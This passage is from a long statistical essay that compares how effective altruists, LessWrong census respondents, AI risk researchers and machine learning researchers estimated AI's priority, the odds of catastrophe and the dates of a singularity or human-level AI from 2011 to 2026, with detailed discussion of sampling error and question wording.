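Highly engaged effective altruists rate AI higher as a cause than less engaged ones do. In 2022, AI had the highest average rating among people who described their engagement as considerable or high. Less engaged respondents rated global poverty highest, and climate change above most other causes. In 2024, highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of the movement's resources to go to the long-term future, which for this question included catastrophic risks, while the others wanted 29.7%.

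The survey's definition of engagement may exaggerate this difference. One reader argued that the survey defines engagement largely by work inside the movement, so someone who works for an ordinary development charity counts as less engaged, however dedicated they are. Moss replied that the pattern also appears with other measures. For example, people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate a share of their income, were more likely to favour long-term causes, even though Giving What We Can began with a focus on poverty.

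A shift towards highly engaged respondents can't explain much of the rise in AI's average rating. Their share of the sample grew from 44% in 2019 to 55% in 2022. Even if they rated AI one point higher than everyone else on the five-point scale, this change would add only 0.11 points to the average. AI's rating also rose among both highly engaged and less engaged respondents.

In 2014, 31% of survey respondents had first heard of effective altruism on LessWrong, and in 2015, 20% had. LessWrong's readers were probably over-represented in 2014, because the survey was posted there but not on the websites of several other groups. Hurford and colleagues found that LessWrong's readers were more likely to support work on existential risk.

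In the 2019 survey, the odds that a LessWrong member would rate AI the top priority were 2.5 times those of a non-member with similar characteristics (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.4). If a non-member had a 15% chance of doing so, a similar member would have had a chance of about 31% (24% to 38%). Rethink Charity warned that its method probably overstated such effects, and its models explained no more than 11% of the variation in ratings.

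In 2017, 62.7% of respondents in the San Francisco Bay Area rated AI a top or near-top priority, compared with 44.6% elsewhere. People who already cared about AI may have moved to the Bay Area to work for the many AI companies and effective altruist organisations there.

The EA Survey has better evidence than the early censuses that individuals changed their minds, although it relies on their own recollections. In 2019, 42% of respondents said they had switched causes since joining the movement. Of those who had switched, 57% had originally focused on poverty, and just over half now chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Some people had left the movement because they disagreed about causes, so those who stayed were probably more sympathetic to long-term causes than those who left.

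*Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers a later poll of effective altruists and AI safety researchers. A commenter noted that actively involved effective altruists gave the highest priority to AI and biosecurity, but that a sample of only such people couldn't show whether more engaged members had different views than less engaged ones. For that comparison, the commenter used the 2022 EA Survey.

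### Priorities and probabilities

A respondent's rating of AI risk is weak evidence of how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, because a donor who wants to reduce a risk also has to consider how much difference extra money would make.

For example, suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but thinks the problem is so hard that another $100 million of research would remove only a thousandth of the risk, or 0.02 percentage points. Another person puts the chance at 2% but thinks so few people are working on the problem that the same money would remove a twentieth of the risk, or 0.1 points. The second person has a reason to value the extra funding five times as much as the first does, despite thinking a catastrophe is a tenth as likely.

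Ratings of AI also reflect moral views. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that effects on the very long-term future were the most important consideration when doing good, and 37% disagreed. Those who agreed tended to rate AI higher, so someone who comes to care more about future generations could move AI from a 3 to a 5 without changing any forecast. A reader commenting on the 2017 results suggested that people might also support near-term causes because they doubted that existential risks were likely or that anyone could avert them. The survey couldn't show how common this was.

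Growing concern for the long-term future probably doesn't explain AI's rise after 2022, because average agreement with the statement about the long-term future fell by about a tenth of a point between 2022 and 2024. Respondents may have come to expect powerful AI sooner, or to think that safety work had become more useful. One reader of the 2024 results said that many effective altruists expected AI to become dangerous within ten years, which would make it a near-term cause. Moss replied that people who rated AI highly still wanted to give almost twice as much to the long-term category as others did.

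Comparing these results directly with the census could mislead, as the answers on nuclear war show. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, nuclear war came second on the disaster question, ahead of AI. In the 2019 EA Survey, nuclear security was one of the two causes least often rated a top or near-top priority. Effective altruists may have thought nuclear war no less likely than LessWrong's readers did, but given it lower priority because they thought that governments were already working on it, that a small movement could do little about it, or that most of humanity would survive.

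The comparison between pandemics and AI has the same problem. Engineered pandemics got more votes than AI in every census from 2011 to 2016, while AI got more than twice as many top ratings as biosecurity in the 2024 EA Survey. Dates aside, one person could easily have given both answers, just as someone who voted for pandemics in the census could still donate to MIRI.

Comparisons within each survey are safer, because everyone compared answered the same question at the same time. In the 2011 census, devoted LessWrong readers were more likely than casual ones to choose AI, and in the EA Survey, highly engaged effective altruists rated AI higher than other members did. The EA Survey result makes it less likely that the 2011 pattern was peculiar to one forum or one year, although the two communities share many members, so the surveys aren't fully independent evidence.

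The EA Survey can't fill the gap in the LessWrong census between 2016 and 2022. Its rating for AI rose in those years, but nobody knows whether LessWrong's readers would still have put humanity's chance of surviving to 2100 at 80%, or much lower.

### Bensinger's survey of people working on AI risk

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked people who worked on long-term AI risk to estimate probabilities. He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Representatives shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. About 117 people received it, and 44 (about 38%) answered. The number of recipients is approximate partly because the survey was posted in an OpenAI chat channel with 85 members, only some of whom did relevant work.

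Bensinger (2021), in *“Existential risk from AI” survey results*, gives the wording of both questions. Each asked for the chance of a future whose overall value would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

| Name used below | Cause in the question | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research" | About 30% | 20% |
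| Misalignment question | "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended" | About 40% | 30% |

To answer the research question, respondents had to compare the real world with an imaginary one in which a huge effort went into AI safety, such as ten thousand top researchers working together for 200 years before anyone built AGI. Someone who thought AI would go wrong even then would give a low answer to this question and a high one to the misalignment question. One person answered 20% and 90%, respectively, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but not sufficient. Others worried that the people who built AGI might ignore the research, or that competition might push them to cut corners.

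The answers ranged from about 2% on both questions to 98% and 96%. Some of this spread came from the wording. One respondent wasn't sure whether a wonderful future that could have been far better still counted as "drastically less". Another gave 50% on the misalignment question, using a broad reading that included futures where nobody ever built sufficiently advanced AI, but said the most plausible narrow reading would lower this to about 15%.

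The wording of both questions is closer to Bostrom's definition of existential risk than to the census's survival question. They had no 2100 deadline, and the outcomes they described didn't require anyone to die. A researcher could answer 30% to the misalignment question and still agree with the census's median of 80% for survival to 2100.

Bensinger's colleagues at MIRI were far more pessimistic than everyone else. When he later broke down the answers to the misalignment question, he got these figures:

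| Affiliation | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 80% | 70% |
| None given | 45% | 35% |
| OpenAI | 21% | 26% |
| All named organisations except MIRI | 28% | 26% |

Only five people said they worked at MIRI, though some of the 17 who gave no affiliation may have worked there too. People at the other organisations were also worried, and half of them put the risk at 26% or more.

### Were the respondents unusually worried?

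Bensinger had expected even more concern, predicting that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of the organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to the research question. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations, 11 (58%) did. If the true share were 80%, a sample of 19 would produce a result this low about one time in forty. Nobody in the survey named DeepMind, one of the five, so the result doesn't show what its researchers thought.

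Other readers found the answers surprisingly high. One compared them with about fifteen earlier estimates of AI risk, many by people at the same organisations, and ranked the survey about fourth highest. He argued that a survey of 44 people should fall nearer the middle unless its questions or respondents were unusual.

Bensinger suspected that the published estimates were too low. He argued that someone who calls a risk small but worth attention sounds like a careful scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a prophet of doom. Pessimists might therefore keep quiet in public and give their real views in an anonymous survey. The reader objected that three earlier anonymous surveys had also produced lower figures. One was the 2008 Oxford survey, whose median estimate for extinction from superintelligent AI was 5%. But that question covered only extinction by 2100, so one would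 expect a lower answer.

MIRI staff account for only a small part of the high average. They made up about 15% of those invited and 19% of respondents who named an affiliation. Among respondents who named an affiliation, the mean on the misalignment question was about 37%. Weighting MIRI's answers at 15% instead of 19% would lower that to about 35%.

Missing responses could make a bigger difference. If the 73 people who didn't respond would have averaged 10% on the misalignment question, the mean for all 117 would have been about 21% instead of 40%. There is no evidence that they were that much more optimistic. People who received the survey at different times responded at nearly the same rate, but that doesn't show what those who never answered thought. Respondents also knew that Bensinger worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high. Some may have followed the online argument that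 prompted the survey, in which he criticised a low estimate.

The best check on Bensinger's survey is another published in 2021, by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett. It had 75 respondents, from many of the same organisations but not OpenAI or DeepMind. Their mean estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 23%, and the median was 10%. The definition included deliberate misuse of AI as well as systems that don't do what people intend, so the estimates should have been higher than on Bensinger's misalignment question.

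Responses from MIRI staff can explain some of the difference in means, because only one of the 43 people who named an affiliation in the second survey worked at MIRI. But they can't explain the difference in medians, because Bensinger's median was still 26%, more than twice the second survey's, after excluding MIRI staff and people who gave no affiliation.

Bensinger also pointed to the answer format. He had let people type any probability, while Carlier, Clarke and Schuett offered a list that started at 0.0001% and had fourteen options below 10% but only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. One of the people who ran that survey also suggested that an "existential catastrophe" might sound less likely than a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been. The two surveys differed in their respondents, wording and answer format, so it isn't possible to separate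 these effects.

The second survey also asked about the next 50 years, for which the mean was lower, at 12%, and the median was 5%. On average, the respondents therefore placed almost half of the risk after about 2071. Bensinger's survey had no deadline, so its 30% and 40% can't safely be compared with the census's 20% for a catastrophe by 2100. The 5% isn't a share of that 20% either, because the second survey used Bostrom's definition, which covers different events from the census's 90% threshold.

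## The censuses of 2022 to 2026

The LessWrong census returned in early 2023, after more than six years without published figures on survival or the singularity. Screwtape, a LessWrong user who helps organise meetups, revived it and has run it every year since.

Results have been published for three of the four censuses in the revived series. Screwtape named the first one after 2022, but it opened in February 2023, judging by a remark in *2022 Survey Results* that December would have been a better time than "February the year after". People therefore answered it two or three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Nearly all of them answered before GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, since 172 of the 186 responses arrived in the first week. The second census opened on 2 December 2023, according to LessWrong's *Surveys*, an index of polls on the site, and the third ran through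 December 2024. The fourth closed around 8 January 2026. Screwtape planned to publish its results later that month, but none can be found.

The table compares the three published censuses with the one from 2014. Quartiles and medians run from low to high.

| Census | When it ran | Responses | Chance of survival to 2100 | Mean | Singularity year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2014 | 1,503 | 55%, **80%**, 90% | 72.1% | 2060, **2090**, 2150 |
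| 2022 | About February 2023 | 186 | 30%, **70%**, 88% | 59.2% | 2035, **2043**, 2060 |
| 2023 | December 2023 | 558 | 30%, **65%**, 80% | 57.6% | 2033, **2040**, 2060 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 279 | 35%, **70%**, 90% | 61.3% | 2032, **2040**, 2060 |

Respondents in 2024 estimated the chance of catastrophe instead of survival, so the 2024 survival figures here are 100% minus the published catastrophe figures. The singularity figures leave out dates in the past and, for 2022 and 2024, dates in the very distant future.

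### Lower odds of reaching 2100

The median estimate of the chance of catastrophe before 2100 was 20% in every published census from 2009 to 2016, and 30%, 35% and 30% in the revived ones. The yearly risk implied by these answers rose more steeply, because less time remained before 2100. It nearly doubled, from about 0.26% in 2014 (20% over 86 years) to about 0.46% in early 2023 (30% over 77 years).

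Estimates of humanity's chance of survival fell much more among pessimists than among optimists. In 2014 a quarter of respondents put the chance at 55% or lower, and by 2023 a quarter put it at 30% or lower. The most optimistic quarter still put it at about 90% in two of the three new censuses.

Some of those low answers may be mistakes, since the 2022 and 2023 results still labeled a question about survival "Global Catastrophic Risk", a contradiction Screwtape noticed while comparing the old data files. But the 2014 results used the same label. If opinions had not changed since 2014, about three in ten respondents would have had to give the probability of catastrophe instead of survival to bring the median down to 65%.

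The 2024 form helps test whether misreading caused the drop, because its label and question finally matched. If misreading had been the cause, the median should have returned to about 80%, but it was 70%. The new wording could also be misread, however. Respondents had to give the probability that "the human race will NOT make it to 2100", with the added qualifier "without any catastrophe that wipes out more than 90% of humanity". Anyone who missed the "NOT" would have given the chance of survival. A reader asked for a version without negatives, which would have been harder to misread.

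People entering decimals instead of percentages can't explain the lower means either. In 2024, only four of 261 people typed 0.5 for the chance that a fair coin comes up heads. If such errors were more common in 2014, the real fall since then was larger than the published figures show.

### The missing disaster vote

The published results don't show whether unfriendly AI now leads the disaster vote. None of the three results posts includes the disaster question or gives separate probabilities for catastrophes caused by AI and by pandemics. The last available vote is from 2016, when AI came third.

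This makes it hard to say why respondents had become more pessimistic. AI is the obvious explanation, since the forum had filled up with posts about it, but by February 2023 COVID-19 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine a year earlier could also have contributed. The share of respondents choosing nuclear war had already been rising for several years by 2016.

Earlier singularity dates alone could have raised the estimates. Suppose someone thinks that a singularity, whenever it comes, has a 25% chance of killing nine-tenths of humanity soon afterwards. With the dates respondents gave in 2014, there would be about a 54% chance of a singularity before 2100, and so a 13.5% chance of an AI catastrophe by then. With the dates given since 2022, the chance of a singularity before 2100 might be 90%, which raises the risk of catastrophe to 22.5%. This person's estimate has risen by nine percentage points,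 nearly as much as the census median did, even though they think AI is no more dangerous than before.

The example treats the spread of dates among respondents as if it were one person's uncertainty, and the 90% is a guess. But it does show that the survival and singularity questions aren't independent evidence of growing alarm. The survival question covers only the years before 2100, which used to leave out many people's worries about AI. With a singularity expected in 2040, it now includes them.

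### A singularity by 2040

Respondents' estimates of the singularity's date changed far more than their estimates of the odds of survival. The median date was 76 years away in 2014 and 64 in 2016, but about 20 in the first revived census and 16 in December 2024.

Estimates of the date of the singularity moved earlier across the whole distribution. Three-quarters of respondents gave 2060 or later in 2014, whereas three-quarters have given 2060 or earlier since 2022. Screwtape was startled to find that the upper quartile had been exactly 2150 in five consecutive surveys before it fell by ninety years to 2060. Screwtape's explanation was that the previous five years of AI felt like "a wild ride" by 2023, which had not been true in 2016.

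The question's wording probably explains little of the change in the median date. The censuses still asked for the year by which a singularity was as likely as not to have happened, assuming that one ever happens. About 72% of respondents gave a date in each of the three new censuses, compared with 78% in 2014, so slightly more of the people who doubted there would be a singularity may have skipped the question. Including them with very late dates would move a median of 2040 to about 2043.

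A reader of the draft 2024 form pointed out that people who found a singularity too unlikely couldn't be distinguished from people who skipped the question. Screwtape agreed to have the first group write "N/A", but the results don't include the number who did.

These dates don't fit the Maes-Garreau law, which would put them near the end of the forecaster's life. The median respondent in December 2024 was 31 and would be only 47 in 2040. Respondents might still be wishing for an early singularity, but not in the way the law describes.

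#### Expert work first, then the singularity

In 2023 the census also asked when AI "will be able to do intellectual tasks that expert humans currently do", which is close to asking about human-level AI. The median answer was 2030, with quartiles of 2026 and 2035. The same people's median date for the singularity was ten years later. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the comparable gap was about thirty years for the most-cited authors and fifteen for the AGI group.

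LessWrong's readers seem to have expected a fairly short wait, which supports the view that many of them had a sudden leap in mind all along. The gap is uncertain, however, because the question could mean that AI must manage all expert tasks or just some. Of the 425 people who answered, 31 gave 2023 or an earlier year, and Screwtape conceded that those who thought GPT had already done it "have a point about the wording". Removing those 31 answers left the median at 2030. If people had read the question as covering every expert task, they would presumably have given later dates, and the gap would be even smaller.

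In 2023, the median respondent saw a 60% chance that OpenAI would release GPT-5 before the end of 2024, but it came out in August 2025. A single miss at 60% isn't much of a failure, though the median forecast did err on the early side.

Screwtape also scored the 80 people who had answered all six of the 2023 questions that could be checked. He used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The average was 0.213. People with more than five years in the community averaged 0.202, but there were only 39 of them, and the difference could easily be luck. As in 2011, the census gives no good reason to trust longtime members' forecasts more than newcomers'.

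### How far chance can move a median

With samples this small, some movement between censuses means nothing. In a random sample of *n* people, the number who fall below the true median behaves like the number of heads in *n* coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. Dividing by *n* and taking 1.96 standard deviations on each side gives a simple rule. In 95% of samples, the sample median falls between the true percentiles

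50 − 98/√*n* and 50 + 98/√*n*.

With 100 answers, that means from about the 40th to the 60th percentile. The more widely people disagree near the middle, the more years or percentage points this range covers. The table gives the 95% range for samples drawn from two of the real distributions, assuming answers are spread evenly between the published quartiles.

| Number of answers | Dates as in 2014 (median 2090) | Dates as in 2023 (median 2040) | Survival as in 2023 (median 65%) |
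|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | 2080 to 2110 | 2038 to 2047 | 53% to 70% |
| 200 | 2082 to 2107 | 2038 to 2046 | 55% to 69% |
| 400 | 2084 to 2102 | 2039 to 2044 | 58% to 68% |
| 1,200 | 2087 to 2097 | 2039 to 2042 | 61% to 67% |

Real answers cluster at round numbers, but the ranges are about right. A small census today estimates the typical predicted date more precisely than a small one would have in 2014, because people now disagree over decades rather than centuries.

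The differences among the three new censuses are well within these ranges. The median estimate of the chance of survival fell from 70% to 65% and then returned to 70%, but this could be noise, so it doesn't show that readers became more pessimistic during 2023 and less so in 2024. The move in the singularity date from 2043 to 2040 could also be noise.

The change since 2014 is larger than chance would probably produce. If the 132 people who gave a usable date in the first revived census had been a random draw from the 2014 respondents, at most about 33 of them, give or take five, would have answered 2043 or earlier. At least 66 did. The mean survival estimate fell by 13 points, and chance would rarely shift it by more than five in a sample of that size.

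The formula assumes that everyone is equally likely to reply, so it doesn't account for changes in the kind of people who reply.

### Before and after ChatGPT and GPT-4

The timing is consistent with ChatGPT having changed people's minds. It came out at the end of November 2022, and respondents to the first census after that gave much earlier dates for the singularity and lower odds of survival than respondents to the one before.

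But the previous census was in 2016, so anything that happened in between could explain the change equally well, including OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020. Many LessWrong readers had followed such systems for years, so a chatbot built on similar technology probably surprised them less than it surprised the general public. The census results are consistent with a median that was already 2045 in the summer of 2022, and with one that was still 2075.

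The community came close to being able to measure whether ChatGPT changed its views. On 7 November 2022 a reader posted a question on LessWrong asking about a 2022 census. A few hundred responses to a census that month would have given a baseline from just before ChatGPT's release, and a second round in February would have shown whether ten weeks of using it had changed the answers.

GPT-4's release is a fairer test because there was a census before and after it. The median date moved from 2043 to 2040, the median probability of survival from 70% to 65%, and the mean probability of survival from 59.2% to 57.6%. All three moved in the expected direction, but each change was small enough to be due to chance. The true change in the mean could be anything from a fall of about seven points to a rise of about four, which is consistent with a moderate effect but not with a shift as large as the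 one between 2016 and early 2023.

Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an early version of GPT-4, reached its first users in February 2023, so some respondents may have anticipated GPT-4's abilities. That would shrink the difference between the two censuses. Still, most of the movement towards earlier dates happened before GPT-4's official release, so the release was not the turning point for LessWrong's readers.

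AI Impacts polled researchers before and after ChatGPT's release, fourteen months apart, which allows a better comparison. The researchers' predicted dates also moved earlier.

### Who was answering?

The rival explanation is that different people filled in the survey, and that LessWrong's readers didn't change their minds. This is worth taking seriously because the 2023 respondents were a much smaller and rather different group.

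Screwtape deliberately advertised the first revived census only on LessWrong, so it reached only people who still visited the site. Of the 182 people who answered whether they had taken an earlier census, 45 (24.7%) had, compared with more than half in 2014. Eighteen percent of respondents worked in AI, up from 4% in 2011.

The increase in AI workers among respondents can't explain much of the shift in dates. If AI workers who all gave very early dates had replaced 14% of the 2014 respondents, the median would have moved from 2090 to about 2080.

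A broader replacement of readers could in principle have brought the median down to 2043. Suppose that the old kind of reader still gave the 2014 answers, so that at most a quarter of them put the singularity at 2043 or earlier. Then at least a third of all respondents would have to be a new kind of reader, every one of whom expected it by 2043. Such a group could have existed, since 72% of respondents were new to the census. But they were not necessarily new to the community. Half of all respondents had been in it for at least five years, and hardly anyone had been able to take a census during that time.

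The three new censuses recruited people differently, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the mix of respondents matters. In December 2023, LessWrong put a banner on its front page and two rationalist podcasts mentioned the survey, which tripled the number of responses. In 2024, Screwtape put less effort into publicizing it, and the number halved. The share of respondents who had taken an earlier census rose from 25% to 31% and then to 52%. The median answers hardly changed, although they should have varied more if they depended heavily on who responded.

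#### What the veterans must have answered

None of the results posts breaks the singularity dates down by time in the community, but the published totals limit what long-standing members can have said. In December 2023, 235 of 525 respondents (45%) had been in the community for more than five years. If they had given the same spread of dates as the 2014 respondents, three-quarters of them, or about a third of all respondents, would have put the singularity after 2060. No more than a quarter of all respondents did.

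So even if every newcomer in 2023 expected a singularity before 2060, the veterans that year gave earlier dates than readers had in 2014. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that veterans kept their views and the results changed only because new readers joined.

The shift towards earlier dates doesn't quite prove that individuals changed their minds. Readers who expected a distant singularity may have lost interest and left as the forum turned towards AI, while those who had always expected it early stayed. That would fit the 2011 survey, in which the more attached readers gave earlier dates.

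The respondents had also read more of Yudkowsky's Sequences. The share who had read at least three-quarters of them was about 44% in 2014, 56% in the first revived census, 49% in 2023 and 55% in 2024. Screwtape suspected that as fewer people found the survey, those who did were "really into Less Wrong". That would lower the average estimate of the odds of survival, but only slightly. Even if people who had read that much put the odds 20 points lower than everyone else, a 12-point rise in their share would lower the mean by only 2.4 points, and it fell by 13.

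Attachment may not have mattered much by then. Screwtape checked which answers in the first revived census correlated with attending meetups, and the correlation for the survival question was 0.001. With 160 people, the analysis could have missed a true correlation of up to about 0.15 in either direction. Meetup attendance is also only one sign of attachment, and the 2011 analysis didn't use it.

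These checks make it likely that many readers came to expect an earlier singularity, and that a more committed and more AI-focused set of respondents added to the shift. The case is weaker for the survival question, because the veterans' answers to it can't be determined in the same way and its wording was confusing.

A direct comparison would be better than any of this arithmetic, and it would need surprisingly few people. Most of the 45 respondents in the first revived census who had taken an earlier one must have done so by 2017. If only 30 of them gave a date and let Screwtape publish it, and their opinions matched those of 2014, then by the formula their median would be 2068 or later in all but a few percent of samples. A median in the 2040s, even from a group this small, would therefore show that the returning readers differed from the 2014 respondents.

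The form still asks for a key that links a person's answers across surveys. Screwtape has kept it to see whether people become more rational as they spend time on the site, but could also use it to check whether individuals changed their singularity dates, for example from 2090 to 2040. No published analysis has done this, and outsiders can't make the comparison because Screwtape removed the keys from the public files for 2022 and 2023 to protect respondents' privacy.

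### Astral Codex Ten's readers

Alexander moved his blog to a new site in 2021 and renamed it Astral Codex Ten. Its *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 respondents, about forty times as many as the 2022 LessWrong census, and its *ACX Survey Results 2024* reports 5,981, about twenty times as many as the 2024 census. Screwtape attributed the difference partly to the invitation that every subscriber to the blog gets by email.

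No published figures can be found from either survey for how concerned readers are about AI or for the dates they predict for it. Both posts link to a public file of individual answers, from about 7,000 people in 2022 and 5,500 in 2024.

The two readerships overlap only partly. Almost half of the people who took the first revived census (88 of 184) had also taken the blog's 2022 survey. *2022 Survey Results* reports that 936 people in the blog's public file considered themselves members of the LessWrong community, 2,846 "sorta" did and 3,009 didn't. About 13% of the blog's respondents called themselves effective altruists in 2022, compared with 28% of LessWrong respondents in 2023.

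Readers with such loose ties might give later dates and better odds of survival than the census does, but that is only a guess.

A survey of this size would settle questions that the census can't. With 7,000 answers, chance moves a median by little more than one percentile. The 936 self-described LessWrong members alone outnumber the respondents to any LessWrong census since 2016, including Screwtape's, and their median would stay within about three percentiles of the true one. If the survey asked the census's survival, disaster and singularity questions word for word, the members' answers could also be compared with those of several thousand less committed readers.

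## Machine learning researchers and forecasters, 2016 to 2026

AI Impacts has polled machine learning researchers four times since 2016 in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The last two rounds, in October 2023 and December 2024, each ran within about two months of a LessWrong census. They are the best available way to check whether LessWrong's readers expect powerful AI sooner, or fear it more, than researchers in the field do.

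### How the surveys work

The organisers invite people who have recently published in leading venues. In 2022 they wrote to authors at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three conferences and a journal, and used the same six venues in 2024. The response rate was 17% in 2022, 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024.

Recruiting from more conferences in 2023 probably didn't change the results much. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) find that the 2023 respondents from the two original conferences, 58% of the total, held very similar opinions to the full sample. Almost all the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

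| Round | Respondents | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2024 dates come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio about a study AI Impacts published in September 2026. The organisers sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies, then removed people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts' announcement, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had almost 1,200 more respondents.

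HLMI in these surveys means that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. This definition sets a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, which required machines to do most professions as well as a typical human. Full automation of labour means that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

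Each respondent gave three estimates in response to one of two question wordings, chosen at random. In the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents said how many years it would take to reach probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years wording, they gave the probability for each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

The wording makes a large difference. In 2023, respondents given the fixed-probabilities wording put even odds on HLMI within 17 years, by 2040, while those given the fixed-years wording put even odds on it within 34 years, by 2057. The fixed-years wording also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. One possible reason is anchoring, as with the year 2100 in the early censuses, since mentioning 50 years on a form could make that seem like a normal wait.

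To combine the answers, the organisers fitted a curve called a gamma distribution to each person's three pairs. The curve gives that person's probability for every year, including the years nobody asked about. They then averaged the curves. If *F₁(t)* is the first person's chance of HLMI by year *t*, and so on for *n* people, the combined chance is

[*F₁(t)* + *F₂(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*] / *n*

and the published date is the year when this reaches 50%.

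That date can differ from the median of people's own 50% dates. Suppose three people give HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 10, 20 and 200 years respectively, and each has the simplest kind of gamma curve, where the chance that HLMI still hasn't arrived halves over each such period. Their chances of HLMI within 20 years are 75%, 50% and about 7%, which average 44%. The combined curve reaches 50% only after 25 or 26 years, later than the median of 20. A few people with very distant dates can therefore make the combined date later, but they move it much less than they would move the mean of the dates, which here is 77 years.

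*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median answer in the 2016 survey for a 50% chance of full automation was 100 years, or 2116, whereas the combined curves give 2136. The question's wording probably accounts for some of the 20-year gap, because only respondents who were given fixed probabilities answered with a number of years.

Gamma curves also eventually reach 100%, so a researcher who thinks machines will never do everything can express this only by giving very low probabilities or very distant years. The census told people with this view to leave the question blank. Doubters therefore make the researchers' date later but don't affect the census date.

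### HLMI by the 2040s

The researchers' date for HLMI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier by the next survey, fourteen months later. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both came out between those last two surveys, so the results can't be used to separate their effects.

To see whether chance could explain the change, Grace and colleagues compared the dates given by people who saw the fixed-probabilities wording. They used Yuen's test, a version of the t-test that sets aside the most extreme answers. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in ten thousand times. Alexander's 2011 check for anchoring needed a similar test.

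In both 2022 and 2023, respondents also estimated when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or coding a payment website. These estimates shifted much less. Respondents gave earlier dates for 21 tasks and later dates for 11, and the average estimate moved only one year earlier. More surprisingly, respondents in the later rounds gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks on the 2016 form.

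Between 2016 and 2023, researchers came to expect most of the skills they were asked about later, but came to expect HLMI, when machines will be able to do everything, earlier. They can't have been deriving their HLMI dates from a list of skills. Perhaps they answered from a general sense of how fast AI was moving, which would have changed a great deal in 2023. The dates look more like impressions than calculations, but they are still evidence of what researchers expected.

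In the December 2024 round, the forecast date for HLMI moved another five years earlier, to 2042. Respondents expected HLMI in 45 years in the 2016 survey and in 18 years in this one. According to Portfolio, the organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than before. The answers were also about 21 months old when published.

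In October 2026 a more recent and much smaller poll by the news site Cybernews asked 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI when AGI would arrive. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought it already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five. Two-thirds therefore put its arrival no later than 2031.

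Those answers don't show that the HLMI date has since dropped by a decade. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. A system could meet that definition without doing physical work, doing every kind of intellectual work, or working cheaply. With 103 respondents, each percentage could also be off by up to ten points by chance alone.

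### Why all jobs come decades after all tasks

The 2024 respondents put full automation of labour 56 years after HLMI, and those in earlier rounds put it 69 to 104 years after. Yet the two milestones are nearly the same. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to think of an occupation they couldn't do.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated.

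The assumption about disruption can't explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. In 2023 the combined forecasts gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, or about 30% by 2037 on a straight line. They gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037. If respondents had the same event in mind for both questions, and their answers differed only because one question allowed for disruption, they must have expected some disaster to prevent the event in two-thirds of the cases where it would otherwise have come by 2037, and hardly anyone expects that much disruption within fourteen years.

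The list of occupations is a better explanation for the later date. People who have just spent a minute thinking of the job that will be automated last have a hard case in mind when they answer the next question, while people who read "every task" without that preparation may picture typical office work. If so, the later date comes from more careful thought about the definition. But it could also come from the surgeon and the shop assistant making people think of hospitals, unions and customers, which they had been told to ignore.

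A third method gave a date close to the HLMI one. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. At the same rate of progress, the median area would reach that level 19 years after the 2023 survey, compared with 24 years for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This agreement only mildly supports the earlier HLMI date, because people who feel that their field is moving fast will give optimistic answers to both questions.

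The survey that produced the researchers' forecast of 2047 therefore also supports 2116. Changes from one round to the next are safer to use, because each round had the same mixture of wordings. Both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, and again in 2024.

### The chance of extinction

All respondents in 2023 were asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each person was also asked one of three questions that were more direct.

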